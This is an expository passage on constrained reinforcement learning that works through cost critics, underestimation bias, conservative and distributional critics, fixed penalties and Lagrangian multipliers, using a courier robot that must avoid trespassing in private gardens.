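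A third kind of critic, which comes from reachability analysis in control theory, forecasts the worst value that a constraint will reach. It needs a graded signal h(s), such as the robot's depth inside a private garden in metres, with negative numbers outside. If nothing is random, the equation is:

Q_h(s, a) = max( h(s), Q_h(s′, a′) )

A forecast of −0.5 means that the robot will pass within half a metre of the boundary but stay outside. The agent can therefore learn about danger from trips on which nothing went wrong, whereas a signal of 0 or 1 is the same for all those trips. However, the designer has to supply a measure of distance for every state, which is easy for a boundary or a speed limit but hard for a breach of privacy. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* contrasts its own method, which needs only a signal of failure, with a reachability method that assumes such a measure.

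Randomness makes the worst value harder to interpret. Suppose a robot is one metre outside a garden. With probability 0.1 it slips half a metre inside, and otherwise it comes no closer. The average worst value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85, which looks safe even though the robot enters the garden on one trip in ten. Control theorists often plan for the worst possible disturbance instead of the average, but this usually requires knowing the equations of motion.

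The sum of costs suits harms that grow with every step, and it suits budgets on expected cost. The probability of a violation suits irreversible harms and limits on the violation rate. The worst value reached suits physical limits with a measurable margin, in settings with little randomness.

Discounting gives distant violations less weight in the first two kinds of critic. Multiplying by γ at each step has the same effect as assuming the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.99, this imaginary episode lasts 100 steps on average. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* used this discount factor in experiments with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

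Removing the discount is safe only if episodes are sure to end. Suppose a robot can wait at the depot forever at no cost. Without discounting, the equation for waiting is Q_C = 0 + Q_C, which holds for any number, so training never corrects a wrong estimate. The equation for the worst value has the same flaw when the estimate is too high. The usual correction is

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max( h(s), Q_h(s′, a′) )

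which gives the waiting robot one answer, h(s).

A discount factor close to 1 also makes the targets noisier, because they depend on more random future events. One compromise is to discount while learning but test the constraint without discounting. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train policies on discounted forecasts but apply the limit to the undiscounted cost measured in real episodes.

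### Whose future behaviour the forecast assumes

A cost forecast holds only for the future policy it assumes. Suppose the courier can stay on a street or enter a lane. Entering the lane leads to a garden with probability 0.1. In the garden, a reward-seeking policy walks on and tramples a flower bed, at a cost of 1, while a cost-minimising policy turns back at no cost.

If the courier follows the reward-seeking policy, Q_C for entering the lane is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A program could instead train the critic with the lowest-cost next action in the target:

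y = c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′), with the minimum taken over all actions a′

The forecast for entering is then 0. This correctly indicates that the courier could still avoid a violation, but it omits the risk from what the courier will actually do.

This affects the choice of route. For example, the street has an expected return of 8 and no violations, while the lane has an expected return of 8.3 if the courier tramples the flower bed when it reaches the garden. Turning back there would lose 6 points, which would lower the lane's expected return to 7.7. At λ = 5, the courier will trample the flower bed, because the 6 points it gains exceed the penalty of 5.

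| Assumption about the garden | Return of the lane | Cost of the lane | Return − 5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier tramples the flower bed | 8.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| The courier turns back | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Return assumes trampling, cost assumes turning back | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 |

The street is better than the lane whether both forecasts assume trampling or both assume turning back. The lane looks better here because the reward forecast assumes trampling while the cost forecast assumes turning back. The courier therefore enters the lane and tramples the flower bed on one trip in ten.

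*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) analyses this problem for an agent divided into subagents, each with its own reward and Q-function. An arbitrator picks the action with the highest total Q-value. If each subagent uses Q-learning, its target uses the next action that is best for that subagent, and the whole agent can learn a suboptimal policy. The agent learns the policy with the highest total reward if the subagents use Sarsa, whose target uses the action the whole agent takes next. In a penalised agent with a fixed λ, one subagent handles the return and the other −λ times the cost. Zhang and Guo's target follows the Sarsa pattern.

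The lowest-cost forecast is appropriate when a separate safety controller will take over, because future behaviour will then minimise cost. Reachability analysis often makes this assumption.

The policy keeps changing during training, so Q_C is always slightly out of date. Steps recorded under an older policy remain usable because c and s′ depend only on s and a, but the program must sample a′ from the current policy instead of reusing the recorded next action. If a filter replaces risky actions before the agent takes them, a′ should be the filtered action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* filters the agent's actions but computes its targets from the unfiltered policy. If the filter works, its cost estimates are therefore too high for the filtered agent, which errs on the side of caution.

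### Why learned forecasts come out too low

Even with a suitable target, learned cost forecasts tend to be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* attributes this to minimisation over noisy estimates. Suppose two routes both have a true Q_C of 0.1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.05 in three cases out of four and 0.15 in the fourth, so it averages 0.075. With ten such routes, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.05, half the true value. In general,

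E[ min( Q_C + noise ) ] ≤ min Q_C

If the target contains a minimum, the error passes into the forecast for the step before, and from there to earlier steps.

Basing the target on the policy's own next action does not remove the problem, because when costs exceed the budget, each update shifts the policy towards actions with low cost estimates, including those whose estimates are low by chance. In standard reinforcement learning, rewards have the opposite bias, because maximisation favours estimates that are too high. The paper argues that underestimating costs does more damage, since it makes high-reward actions that break the constraint look acceptable.

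To measure the bias, the researchers trained agents with two established methods: constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits both the expected cost and the size of each policy update, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty weight with a feedback controller. They compared the critics' estimates with the discounted cost averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training, across several environments. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this error, since a critic may also underestimate cost because its data contain few violations.

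Shmueli and Shperberg found a similar error from a different source. Their agents learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts rewards, costs and next states. They compared predicted and real costs over stretches of 14 steps, and the model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33% in a battle from the video game StarCraft, where losing units counts as cost, and 35% for a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The exception was a run with almost no real cost.

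In the StarCraft battle, errors in the cost of individual situations were less than 1% of the real cost, so most of the shortfall seems to come from predicting too few dangerous situations.

The remedy in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* is memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), which adds an extra cost near places where violations have happened. The program stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost. For every new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of

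0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

An identical state has a similarity of 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of about 0.09. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities, which the program then rescales. It enters the target with a weight β:

y = c + β × (extra cost) + γQ_C(s′, a′)

The program raises β when the forecast is below the cost seen on recent runs and lowers it when the forecast is above that cost. Another factor shrinks β over time, so the extra cost eventually disappears. The proof that the forecasts converge to the correct values depends on this factor and covers only finite problems with the estimates stored in a table.

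The researchers tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running with a speed limit, with six random seeds per method. MICE reduced constraint violations compared with the methods it was built on, with similar returns, and its forecasts were close to the true costs. When the researchers replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. The benefit evidently depended on adding the cost in the right places, not just on being more cautious everywhere.

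They also tried a simpler remedy, training two critics and using the larger of their estimates. This reduced the bias, and they attribute what remained to correlation between the two networks' errors.

### A violation missing from the training data

MICE can raise forecasts only near violations that the agent has already experienced. Shmueli and Shperberg give a small example of what can happen when the violation is missing from the cost model's training data. The agent chooses once between two actions and has a cost budget of 0. The reward predictions are exact, but the predicted cost is 0 for both actions.

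| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Reward − λ × predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy picks the unsafe action at every finite λ because it learns only from predicted costs, which are the same for both actions. Each round, the training program measures a real cost above the budget and raises λ by a fixed amount, so λ grows without limit while the behaviour does not change.

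A forecast that is too low by a constant factor is a much less serious error than a forecast of 0. If every Q_C is half its true value, doubling λ restores the intended penalty, but no value of λ can compensate for a forecast of 0.

The example assumes that the model never learns from the violations that drive λ up. In most training loops, those violations also enter the stored data, so the model can correct itself. It may still fail if violations are very rare or if its representation omits the detail that signals danger. A model that always predicts 0 for a violation that occurs once in 1,000 steps has an average error of only 0.001 per step, so a low average error is weak evidence that the model predicts violations. Shmueli and Shperberg's analysis suggests a better check, which is to measure the share of real violations that the model predicted in the states the policy visits.

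They also train their world model to predict costs as well as rewards, so that it retains the details that matter for cost.

### Deliberately pessimistic critics

One response to forecasts that are too low is to push them up on purpose. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does this by adding a term to the usual loss:

loss = α × ( average Q_C of stored actions − average Q_C of actions from the current policy ) + ½ × average of (Q_C − y)²

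Reducing this loss raises the forecasts for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The weight α sets the strength of the effect. With one decision and a table of estimates, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q_C(s, a) = y + α( π(a | s) / D(a | s) − 1 )

where y is the average target and D(a | s) is the share of stored steps in state s that took action a.

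Suppose the stored data contain 10% garden trips and 90% pavement trips, while the courier's current policy crosses the garden on 40% of trips. With α = 0.05, the garden's forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.35, because the policy chooses the garden four times as often as it appears in the data. The pavement's forecast falls from 0.02 to about 0.003. The policy's average forecast rises from 0.092 to 0.142. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy on average but can be optimistic about single actions, which matters if a designer uses the forecasts to veto them individually.

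The researchers tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, such as walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it. They report up to 50% fewer failures during training than with earlier methods. In the four tasks they plot, rewards were similar or better. CPO and a method that measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

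Even with the limit on the failure probability set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times, mainly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. The researchers accept that an agent that learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal has to fail a few times.

Pessimism of this kind depends on how the policy differs from the data, so it offers little protection against a violation that the data never contain. In the two-action example, it would raise the forecast for the unsafe action when the policy began to favour it. As the new behaviour filled the stored data, the ratio π/D would approach 1 and the extra pessimism would disappear. By then, the agent would need to have recorded some violations and learned from them.

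### Critics of the whole cost distribution

An ordinary critic learns only the average of the future cost. Suppose one route always has a cost of 2, and another has a cost of 20 on one trip in ten and 0 otherwise. Both have a Q_C of 2, but a designer who wants to limit the worst outcomes needs to tell them apart. A distributional critic learns the whole distribution of the total cost Z_C, which satisfies its own Bellman equation:

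Z_C(s, a) has the same distribution as c + γZ_C(s′, a′)

A common way to train such a critic is quantile regression. The network has several outputs for each action, for example ten for the levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The total cost should be at or below the 95% output with a probability of about 0.95. The loss for the output at level τ multiplies each error by τ if the target is above the output and by 1 − τ if it is below. At the 95% level, an output that is too low therefore has 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The targets are c plus γ times each output of the older copy for the next state and action.

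For the first route, all ten outputs settle at 2. For the second, the top output settles at 20 and the other nine at 0. Both routes average 2, but a designer can avoid the second by basing the penalty on the top output.

A distributional critic brings little benefit for the courier, because each trip has a cost of 0 or 1 and the average already determines the whole distribution. It can even do harm by missing rare violations. Only 2% of pavement trips end in a violation, so all ten outputs for the pavement would be 0, including the one for the 95% level. The critic would need outputs above the 98% level to register these violations. It also describes only the randomness in the data, so every output is 0 when the data contain no violations, even if the agent has made very few trips.

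### Training on recorded violations

When the data lacks violations, the most direct remedy is to add some. Srinivasan and colleagues let their agent fail in a setting where failures do little harm. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* lets the designer fill the store with existing records before training starts, and the MICE paper proposes building its memory of unsafe states from such records when new violations would be unacceptable.

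Accident records usually overrepresent violations. Suppose a company's couriers crossed gardens on 500 trips and committed violations on 100 of them. The company kept records of all 100 trips with violations but only 100 of the other 400. A critic trained on these records would estimate the violation probability at 0.5 instead of 0.2. Giving each record without a violation a weight of 4 corrects the estimate. If nobody knows how many uneventful trips are missing, the designer can use the records to learn which situations are dangerous, but not to estimate how often violations happen.

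The same issue arises when a program trains the network on rare violations more often than they occur. If the cost is partly random, the extra copies raise the forecast. They are harmless if the state and action fully determine the cost, because the correct forecast is then the same however often an example is repeated.

Records from other couriers are useful only if they include the state, action and next state at each step, which the program needs to compute a target for the robot's own policy. If a log records only that a trip ended in a complaint, that outcome reflects what the courier did after each step, and the robot might act differently.

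### When the definition of a violation changes

If a court ruling or a new law changes what counts as a violation after the agent has learned Q_C, the critic normally has to be retrained, because its weights combine information about which states the agent will visit with information about the cost of each state. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) separate the two in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*.

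Their method describes each state and action with a list of features φ(s, a), and predicts the immediate cost as a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s, a). A second network learns the successor features M(s, a), which are the expected discounted totals of the features under the current policy:

M(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Since each cost is a weighted sum of features, the cost forecast is the same weighted sum of their totals:

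Q_C(s, a) = w · M(s, a)

Suppose the two features count steps on a lawn and steps on a driveway. One route has expected totals of 10 lawn steps and 0 driveway steps, and the other has 2 and 6. If each lawn step counts as 1 and driveway steps don't count, Q_C is 10 for the first route and 2 for the second. If a new rule also counts each driveway step as 0.5, Q_C becomes 10 and 5. The designer only has to relabel some steps and refit w, not relearn M. The reward forecast uses the same M with different weights, so both forecasts assume the same future behaviour.

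The new forecast is correct only for the old policy. When the agent reacts to the new costs, it goes to different places, and M becomes outdated. Girstl and colleagues say that the full network generally needs retraining if the policy changes too much.

This was tested in a simulated grid where an agent walks to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area. After training, the forbidden area was changed from a diamond to a square, and refitting only the reward and cost weights was enough to shift the agent's paths around it. A harder test largely swapped the forbidden and permitted areas. The agent still found a workable path, but further training sometimes made the results worse unless the network that computes the features had first been given random positions from the whole grid. Without these, the agent had no useful features for areas it had previously avoided.

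The grid has only two dimensions and four actions, and the researchers acknowledge that the method struggles in complex environments, where costs are rarely a simple weighted sum of learned features. The method also works only for sums of costs. A critic with the (1 − c) factor stops counting at the first violation, so redefining a violation changes the point at which counting stops, and reweighting M cannot correct for that.

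## Setting a fixed penalty

The simplest way to use a cost forecast is to choose a penalty P before training and subtract it for every violation. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest J_R − P × J_C. It will keep committing violations if P is too small, and give up return to avoid risks people would accept if P is too large. A designer who knows the highest return the task can bring and the violation rate people will tolerate can calculate a large enough P.

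### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that expected returns lie between 0 and R_max, that there is no discounting, and that some policy with an expected return of R_0 never commits a violation. The best policy under the penalty, π, must score at least as well as this safe policy, which never pays anything:

J_R(π) − P × J_C(π) ≥ R_0

J_R(π) is at most R_max, and the violation rate is at most the expected number of violations, J_C(π), so

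violation rate ≤ J_C(π) ≤ (R_max − R_0) / P

The designer can keep the violation rate at or below δ by setting P = (R_max − R_0)/δ. A designer who does not know R_0 can use P = R_max/δ, because R_0 is at least 0. If returns can be negative, the gap between the highest and lowest possible return replaces R_max in the second formula.

For the courier, R_max is 10 and taking the long way gives an R_0 of 5. With δ = 0.05, the first formula gives a penalty of 100 and the second gives 200. The table compares the bound with what the robot does.

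| Penalty P | Best route | Violation rate | Bound, 5/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11.1 | Private garden | 0.2 | Above 0.45 |
| 11.1 to 150 | Pavement | 0.02 | 0.45 down to 0.033 |
| Above 150 | Long way | 0 | Below 0.033 |

With a penalty of 100, the robot takes the pavement and meets the limit. At 200, it goes the long way, which lowers its return by 3 points and makes it safer than the limit requires. A penalty of 12 would have been enough, but to find it the designer would need to know the return and violation probability of every route, which the robot learns only in training.

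The bound holds for the policy with the highest penalised return. If training stops e points short of that return, the bound rises to (R_max − R_0 + e)/P.

### Which probability goes into the formula

Bajgar and Horenovsky's formula has the same form. For a right that the system should respect with probability at least p, they set the penalty at −R_max/p, where R_max is the highest return the system can get from its task.

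Taken literally, this formula does not work. If the courier should respect the garden owner's right with probability 0.95, the penalty is 10/0.95, or about 10.5. Crossing the garden is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 10.5 = 7.9 and taking the pavement 8 − 0.02 × 10.5 = 7.79, so the robot crosses the garden and commits a violation on one trip in five. Raising the required probability p lowers the penalty, which is unlikely to be the intended effect. With p = 1 the penalty falls to 10, while with p = 0.5 it rises to 20, which is enough to make the robot take the pavement.

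The penalty R_max/p works if p is the tolerated probability of a violation. With p = 0.05, the penalty is 200, in line with the derivation above. Any plan with a violation probability above 0.05 has an expected penalty of more than 10, which is more than it could earn, so the robot goes the long way. This is safe, though again stricter than asked. A designer who prefers to state how often the system should respect the right can let p be that probability and use R_max/(1 − p).

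### Violations that come late

Discounting can make the calculated penalty too small to prevent a violation whose harm comes later. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 200 applied 500 steps from now reduces the present value by only 200 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.3. Suppose the courier can earn 10 points immediately by taking a shortcut over an old drain, which will certainly collapse 500 steps later and flood someone's garden. The shortcut has a value of 8.7, which is higher than that of any of the three ordinary routes at the same penalty.

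The effect depends on the delay between the reward and the violation. If both are 500 steps ahead, discounting shrinks them equally. If every violation comes within T steps, each episode with a violation adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so P = R_max/(δγᵀ) restores the guarantee. With T = 500, the courier would need a penalty of about 30,000.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) analyses this delay for deterministic systems in which failure must never happen. It separates the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, called the viability kernel, from those in which failure is inevitable. For example, a robot that has driven off a shelf is still intact as it falls, but no action can prevent it from breaking when it lands.

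Their main theorem assumes an upper limit, T_f, on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold P* above which any penalty ensures that the best policy never fails if it starts in the viability kernel, and that it earns the highest return of any safe policy. The proof uses the fact that once failure is unavoidable, an agent can collect only a limited amount of reward before it incurs the penalty. A large enough penalty therefore gives every state outside the kernel a lower value than every state inside it. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so raising it further does not change their value.

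For a system that moves in steps, a sufficient threshold is

P* = ( A + B/γ − V_min ) / γ^T_f

where

- A is r(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ), with r the highest reward per step in a doomed state, so it bounds what the agent can collect before it fails
- B is the highest reward for an action that leads out of safety (or is taken outside it) minus the lowest reward for one that keeps the agent safe
- V_min is the return from the worst safe state under the best safe policy.

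Massiani and colleagues work through the shelf example in continuous time. Their robot loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but gains a point per unit of time while falling, which gives it an incentive to drive off. Each unit of delay reduces a reward's weight by 63%. Their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and about 295 if it lasts five. Discounting less lowers the threshold at first. But when staying safe brings negative rewards, as it does here, discounting less also gives those rewards more weight, and the threshold eventually rises again.

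The reward function matters as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. Subtracting reward for high speed and thrust raised the required penalty to 136, because some safe states then scored worse than states where failure was unavoidable.

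These results suggest that designers should avoid rewarding states that inevitably lead to failure or penalising the agent for staying safe. Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. For the courier, this would mean applying the penalty for damaging the drain when the robot drives over it.

They expect the theorem to extend to random disturbances if some policy can stay safe under every disturbance. They leave open whether it still holds when neural networks approximate the values, because updating an unsafe state's value then also changes the values of safe states.

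### Randomness and tolerated risk

The courier's world is random, but a finite penalty can still prevent all violations because the long way is safe. The pavement earns 3 points more than the long way but carries a 0.02 risk of a violation, so the threshold for the penalty is 3/0.02 = 150. If the risk were 0.001, the threshold would be 3,000. The penalty needed to exclude every risk grows without limit as the risks get smaller, which is a good reason to set a tolerated violation rate instead.

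A fixed penalty is also poor at achieving a tolerated rate of violations. With a budget of 0.05, the courier's best policy was to cross the garden with probability 1/6, and no fixed penalty reliably produces that policy. The robot always crosses if the penalty is below 11.1 and never crosses if it is higher. At exactly 11.1 both routes have the same value, so every mixture of them is equally good, including crossing every time. Massiani and colleagues construct a two-action example with the same flaw and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. The methods in the next section adjust the penalty during training, which helps with choosing it but doesn't remove the tie between routes.

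Another option is to penalise only the expected cost above the budget. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, points out that the shape of this penalty matters. If the courier crosses the garden on a share x of trips and otherwise takes the pavement, its return is 8 + 2x and its expected cost is 0.02 + 0.18x. A penalty proportional to the excess over 0.05 gives exactly the right lottery once its weight is above 11.1. A penalty on the square of the excess is almost zero when the excess is tiny, so the robot always goes slightly over the budget. At a weight of 1,000 its expected cost is about 0.056, and no finite weight brings it down to 0.05. Both penalties apply to the policy's average cost, so the training program has to estimate that average instead of subtracting points at each violation.

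Many training algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. The best policy then gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty removes the risk completely. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty still makes the best policy safe to within any chosen tolerance above zero. With a penalty of 200 and the standard bonus at weight 1, the courier's best policy takes the pavement on 27% of trips, although the long way has a higher value. The policy's violation rate is about 0.5%.

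An infinite penalty would enforce the constraint if a safe policy exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, lets the penalty grow without limit and shows that if the best policy still has a finite value, it satisfies the constraint with probability 1. The best policy's value is finite if any compliant policy has a finite return. If there is no such policy, every policy scores minus infinity. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise finds that under an infinite penalty, an optimal policy exists only for states from which some policy is guaranteed to stay within the limits.

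If roadworks closed the long way, for example, a courier with an infinite penalty would rank the pavement and the garden equally, since both carry some risk of a violation. With a penalty of 20, it would take the pavement. In general, if the lowest achievable expected number of violations is m, and a policy that achieves it returns R_1, the argument above shows that the optimal policy's expected number of violations is at most m + (R_max − R_1)/P, which falls towards m as the penalty P grows.

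### Large penalties in training

The formulas favour large penalties, but these are harder to learn from. At P = 200, a pavement trip costs the robot 200 points with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so the penalty has a standard deviation of 28 points. The pavement and the long way differ by only 1 point, and the robot needs about 3,100 trips on the pavement before the standard error of its average falls to half a point. A separate cost critic has the same difficulty, because an error of 0.005 in Q_C can cancel the difference. *CSPO* warns that large penalties make policy updates noisier and can make the agent overly cautious. Massiani and colleagues add that large penalties can discourage exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

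Designers often pick the penalty by rule of thumb. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a model rally car with a penalty of 1,000, which they describe as heuristically selected, and used 1,500 for a small aircraft. In simulation, the car's policy still broke a constraint in 7 of 100 cluttered courses and in 16 of 100 courses with dead ends. A planner that used what the policy had learned, and estimated the probability of a violation while driving, had no violations in either set. The penalty may have been large enough for an ideal policy, but the bound does not cover a trained network that observes only part of its surroundings.

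### Ethical penalties in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested fixed penalties in Craftax, a video game in which an agent gathers resources, fights and tries to stay alive. They defined three kinds of violation and trained separate agents for each:

- killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, when the agent could grow plants for food instead
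- cutting more than eight units of wood in an episode
- killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

Singh and colleagues gave each violation a penalty of 10 and combined this penalty with three rules for ending an episode. The "absolute" rule ends the episode at the first violation, the "calculated" rule ends it at the fourth, and the "heuristic" rule never ends it early. Ending an episode early adds to the penalty because the agent also loses any reward it would have earned later. This loss is large at the beginning of an episode and close to zero near the end.

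To compare the agents fairly, the researchers then ran all of them in a version of the game without penalties or early endings and counted every violation. The results for killing harmless creatures were:

| Training | Mean return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.1 | 7.3 | 95% |
| Penalty of 1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 76% |
| Penalty of 10, heuristic rule | 31.8 | 0.023 | 1% |

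One additional kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent, which explains why most kills remained profitable with a penalty of 1 but not with a penalty of 10. Using the formula R_max/δ to reach a violation rate of 1% would have required a penalty of about 3,700. This is far more than was needed, because the agent has almost complete control over whether it kills a cow. The formula has to allow for tempting actions with a small risk of violation, like the courier's pavement, and this game has few of them.

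The average also doesn't show how violations cluster. With a penalty of 1, 13.8% of episodes had more than one kill, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 2.2 kills. Singh and colleagues compared this with a rule that scores each episode as a whole. The return counts almost in full if the episode has at most one kill and for almost nothing if it has more, with a further penalty of 1 per kill. An agent trained with this rule, which could see its running totals, exceeded one kill in only 0.4% of episodes, with a mean return of 34.2. An agent whose penalty adjusted automatically during training had nearly the same mean return, 34.3, and exceeded one kill in 1.3% of episodes.

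The study covers one game, with three training runs per setting. The rule about distant enemies was a weak test, because even the agent without a penalty hardly ever broke it.

### Can a finite penalty stand for a right?

A large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty, as the 1,000-point delivery through the garden showed. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that some acts should be ruled out whatever they would achieve. If an AI system concludes that killing millions of people would be for the best, it is much more likely that the system has the wrong goals than that its designers would want the killings. A finite penalty gives little protection in that case, because the system weighs it against the same faulty estimate of value.

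Absolute duties have a well-known problem with risk. Banning only acts that are certain to kill would permit an act with a 90% chance of killing, while banning acts with any chance of killing would rule out driving to the shops. In Barrington's solution, the agent estimates how much each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds this to the nearest multiple of some number, and chooses the act with the lowest result, breaking ties in favour of the highest expected value. If the courier robot rounds Q_C to the nearest 0.1, the garden stays at 0.2 while the pavement and the long way both become 0. It then takes the pavement, which has the higher expected value of the two, even if the garden would return 1,000.

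Rounding small risks to zero causes two problems that a finite penalty avoids. The first is that it can lead to odd choices. Barrington imagines that Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill, is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is up, firing would kill her but save many other people. If not, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie should not fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, because killing is forbidden, or if he knows it is empty, because firing would save no one. But if he does not know, the 1% risk may round to zero, and then he should fire because he might save many people. Barrington accepts this result as reasonable for someone with absolute duties. The second problem is that small risks add up. Fifty trips on the pavement lead to one violation on average, although the risk of each trip rounds to zero, so Barrington suggests finer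 rounding for an agent that has already taken risks.

Barrington also proposes training agents with a penalty for taking unacceptable risks, even when no harm results. For example, an agent that prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient should lose points even if the patient recovers. To apply this, a designer with a cost critic would base the penalty on an act's predicted risk instead of its outcome.

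Bajgar and Horenovsky base their approach on the law, which sets finite penalties even for violations of absolute rights. They argue that the penalty should be high enough for the system's owner to regard it as a serious loss, such as a large share of profits. They note that society already accepts some risk to life from useful technology, and estimate that road traffic in the United States killed about 1.3 people per 10,000 registered vehicles in 2018.

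The two positions are similar in that both allow small risks and forbid or discourage large ones. They differ when the risk is large and the reward is enormous. The comparison with the law is weakest in that case, since a fine deters a company partly because the company's possible gains are also limited, while an agent's reward may have no limit.

### Capping the reward

Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise this problem and call for "Human Rights Primacy", the principle that no other goal should override the protection of rights and so create a serious risk to them. One way to achieve this is to cap the total reward the system can earn from all its other tasks. With a cap of 10 and a penalty of 200, no reward can justify a risk above 0.05. The penalty is finite, but the limit on risk is as firm as an absolute rule. Below the limit, the penalty still gives the robot a reason to prefer safer routes.

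A capped score does not suit some goals. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of a system that should maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants. A designer could compress the scale so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99. More descendants would still score higher, but the system would rank gambles differently. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100. On the new scale, the first gamble is worth 24.75 points and the second 45, so the system picks the one the owner likes less, even when nobody's rights are at risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky conclude that such tasks may need another solution.

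They also mention that competition law scales fines to a company's turnover. Applied to single plans, the same idea would remove the need for a cap. If a plan has return R and violation probability q, and the penalty is R/δ, the plan is worth

R − q × R/δ = R(1 − q/δ)

If the return is positive, this is negative whenever q is above δ, no matter how large the return is, and it doesn't change the value of gambles with no risk of a violation. But it can be too strict with small risks. With δ = 0.05, the pavement is worth 8 × (1 − 0.4) = 4.8, so the courier goes the long way even though the pavement's risk is within the limit.

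## Letting training adjust the penalty

A fixed penalty is hard to choose because the right amount depends on returns and risks that the agent discovers only in training. Lagrangian methods let the designer choose the budget d instead. The training program then adjusts the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of expected cost, raising it when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it when the agent stays below.

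### Turning the budget into a price

The Lagrangian combines the return J_R(π) and the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, so L equals the return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

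Lagrangian methods reverse the order, because it is easier to train an agent when λ is known. Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. For the courier with a budget of 0.05, D(λ) is the largest of three numbers:

- private garden: 10 − 0.15λ
- pavement: 8 + 0.03λ
- long way: 5 + 0.05λ

D(λ) is at least the best return within the budget, because the second term of L cannot reduce the score of a policy that meets the budget. The program therefore looks for the λ with the lowest D(λ). For the courier, D(λ) falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 8.33 at λ = 11.1, where the garden and the pavement score the same, and then rises. The best return within the budget is also 8.33, which the courier gets by crossing the garden on one trip in six.

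To find the lowest point, the program uses the slope of D, which is d − J_C(π) for the policy π that is best at the current λ. Moving λ against the slope gives the update

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) )

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents λ from becoming negative, since a negative λ would reward violations. If the designer has set a budget for each of several rights, each right gets its own multiplier.

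The multiplier at the lowest point also measures how fast the courier's best return rises as the budget grows. At 11.1, raising the budget by 0.01 raises the best return by about 0.11. With a budget of 0.2 or more, the courier can always cross the garden, so extra budget doesn't raise the return and the multiplier is 0.

### How the critics change the policy

If the policy is a neural network, the program adjusts its weights slightly in each round to make better actions more probable. It judges an action by its advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of the policy's actions in the same state. The reward critic supplies one advantage, A_R, and the cost critic another, A_C. The program combines them:

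A(s, a) = A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)

The budget does not appear because it is the same for every action.

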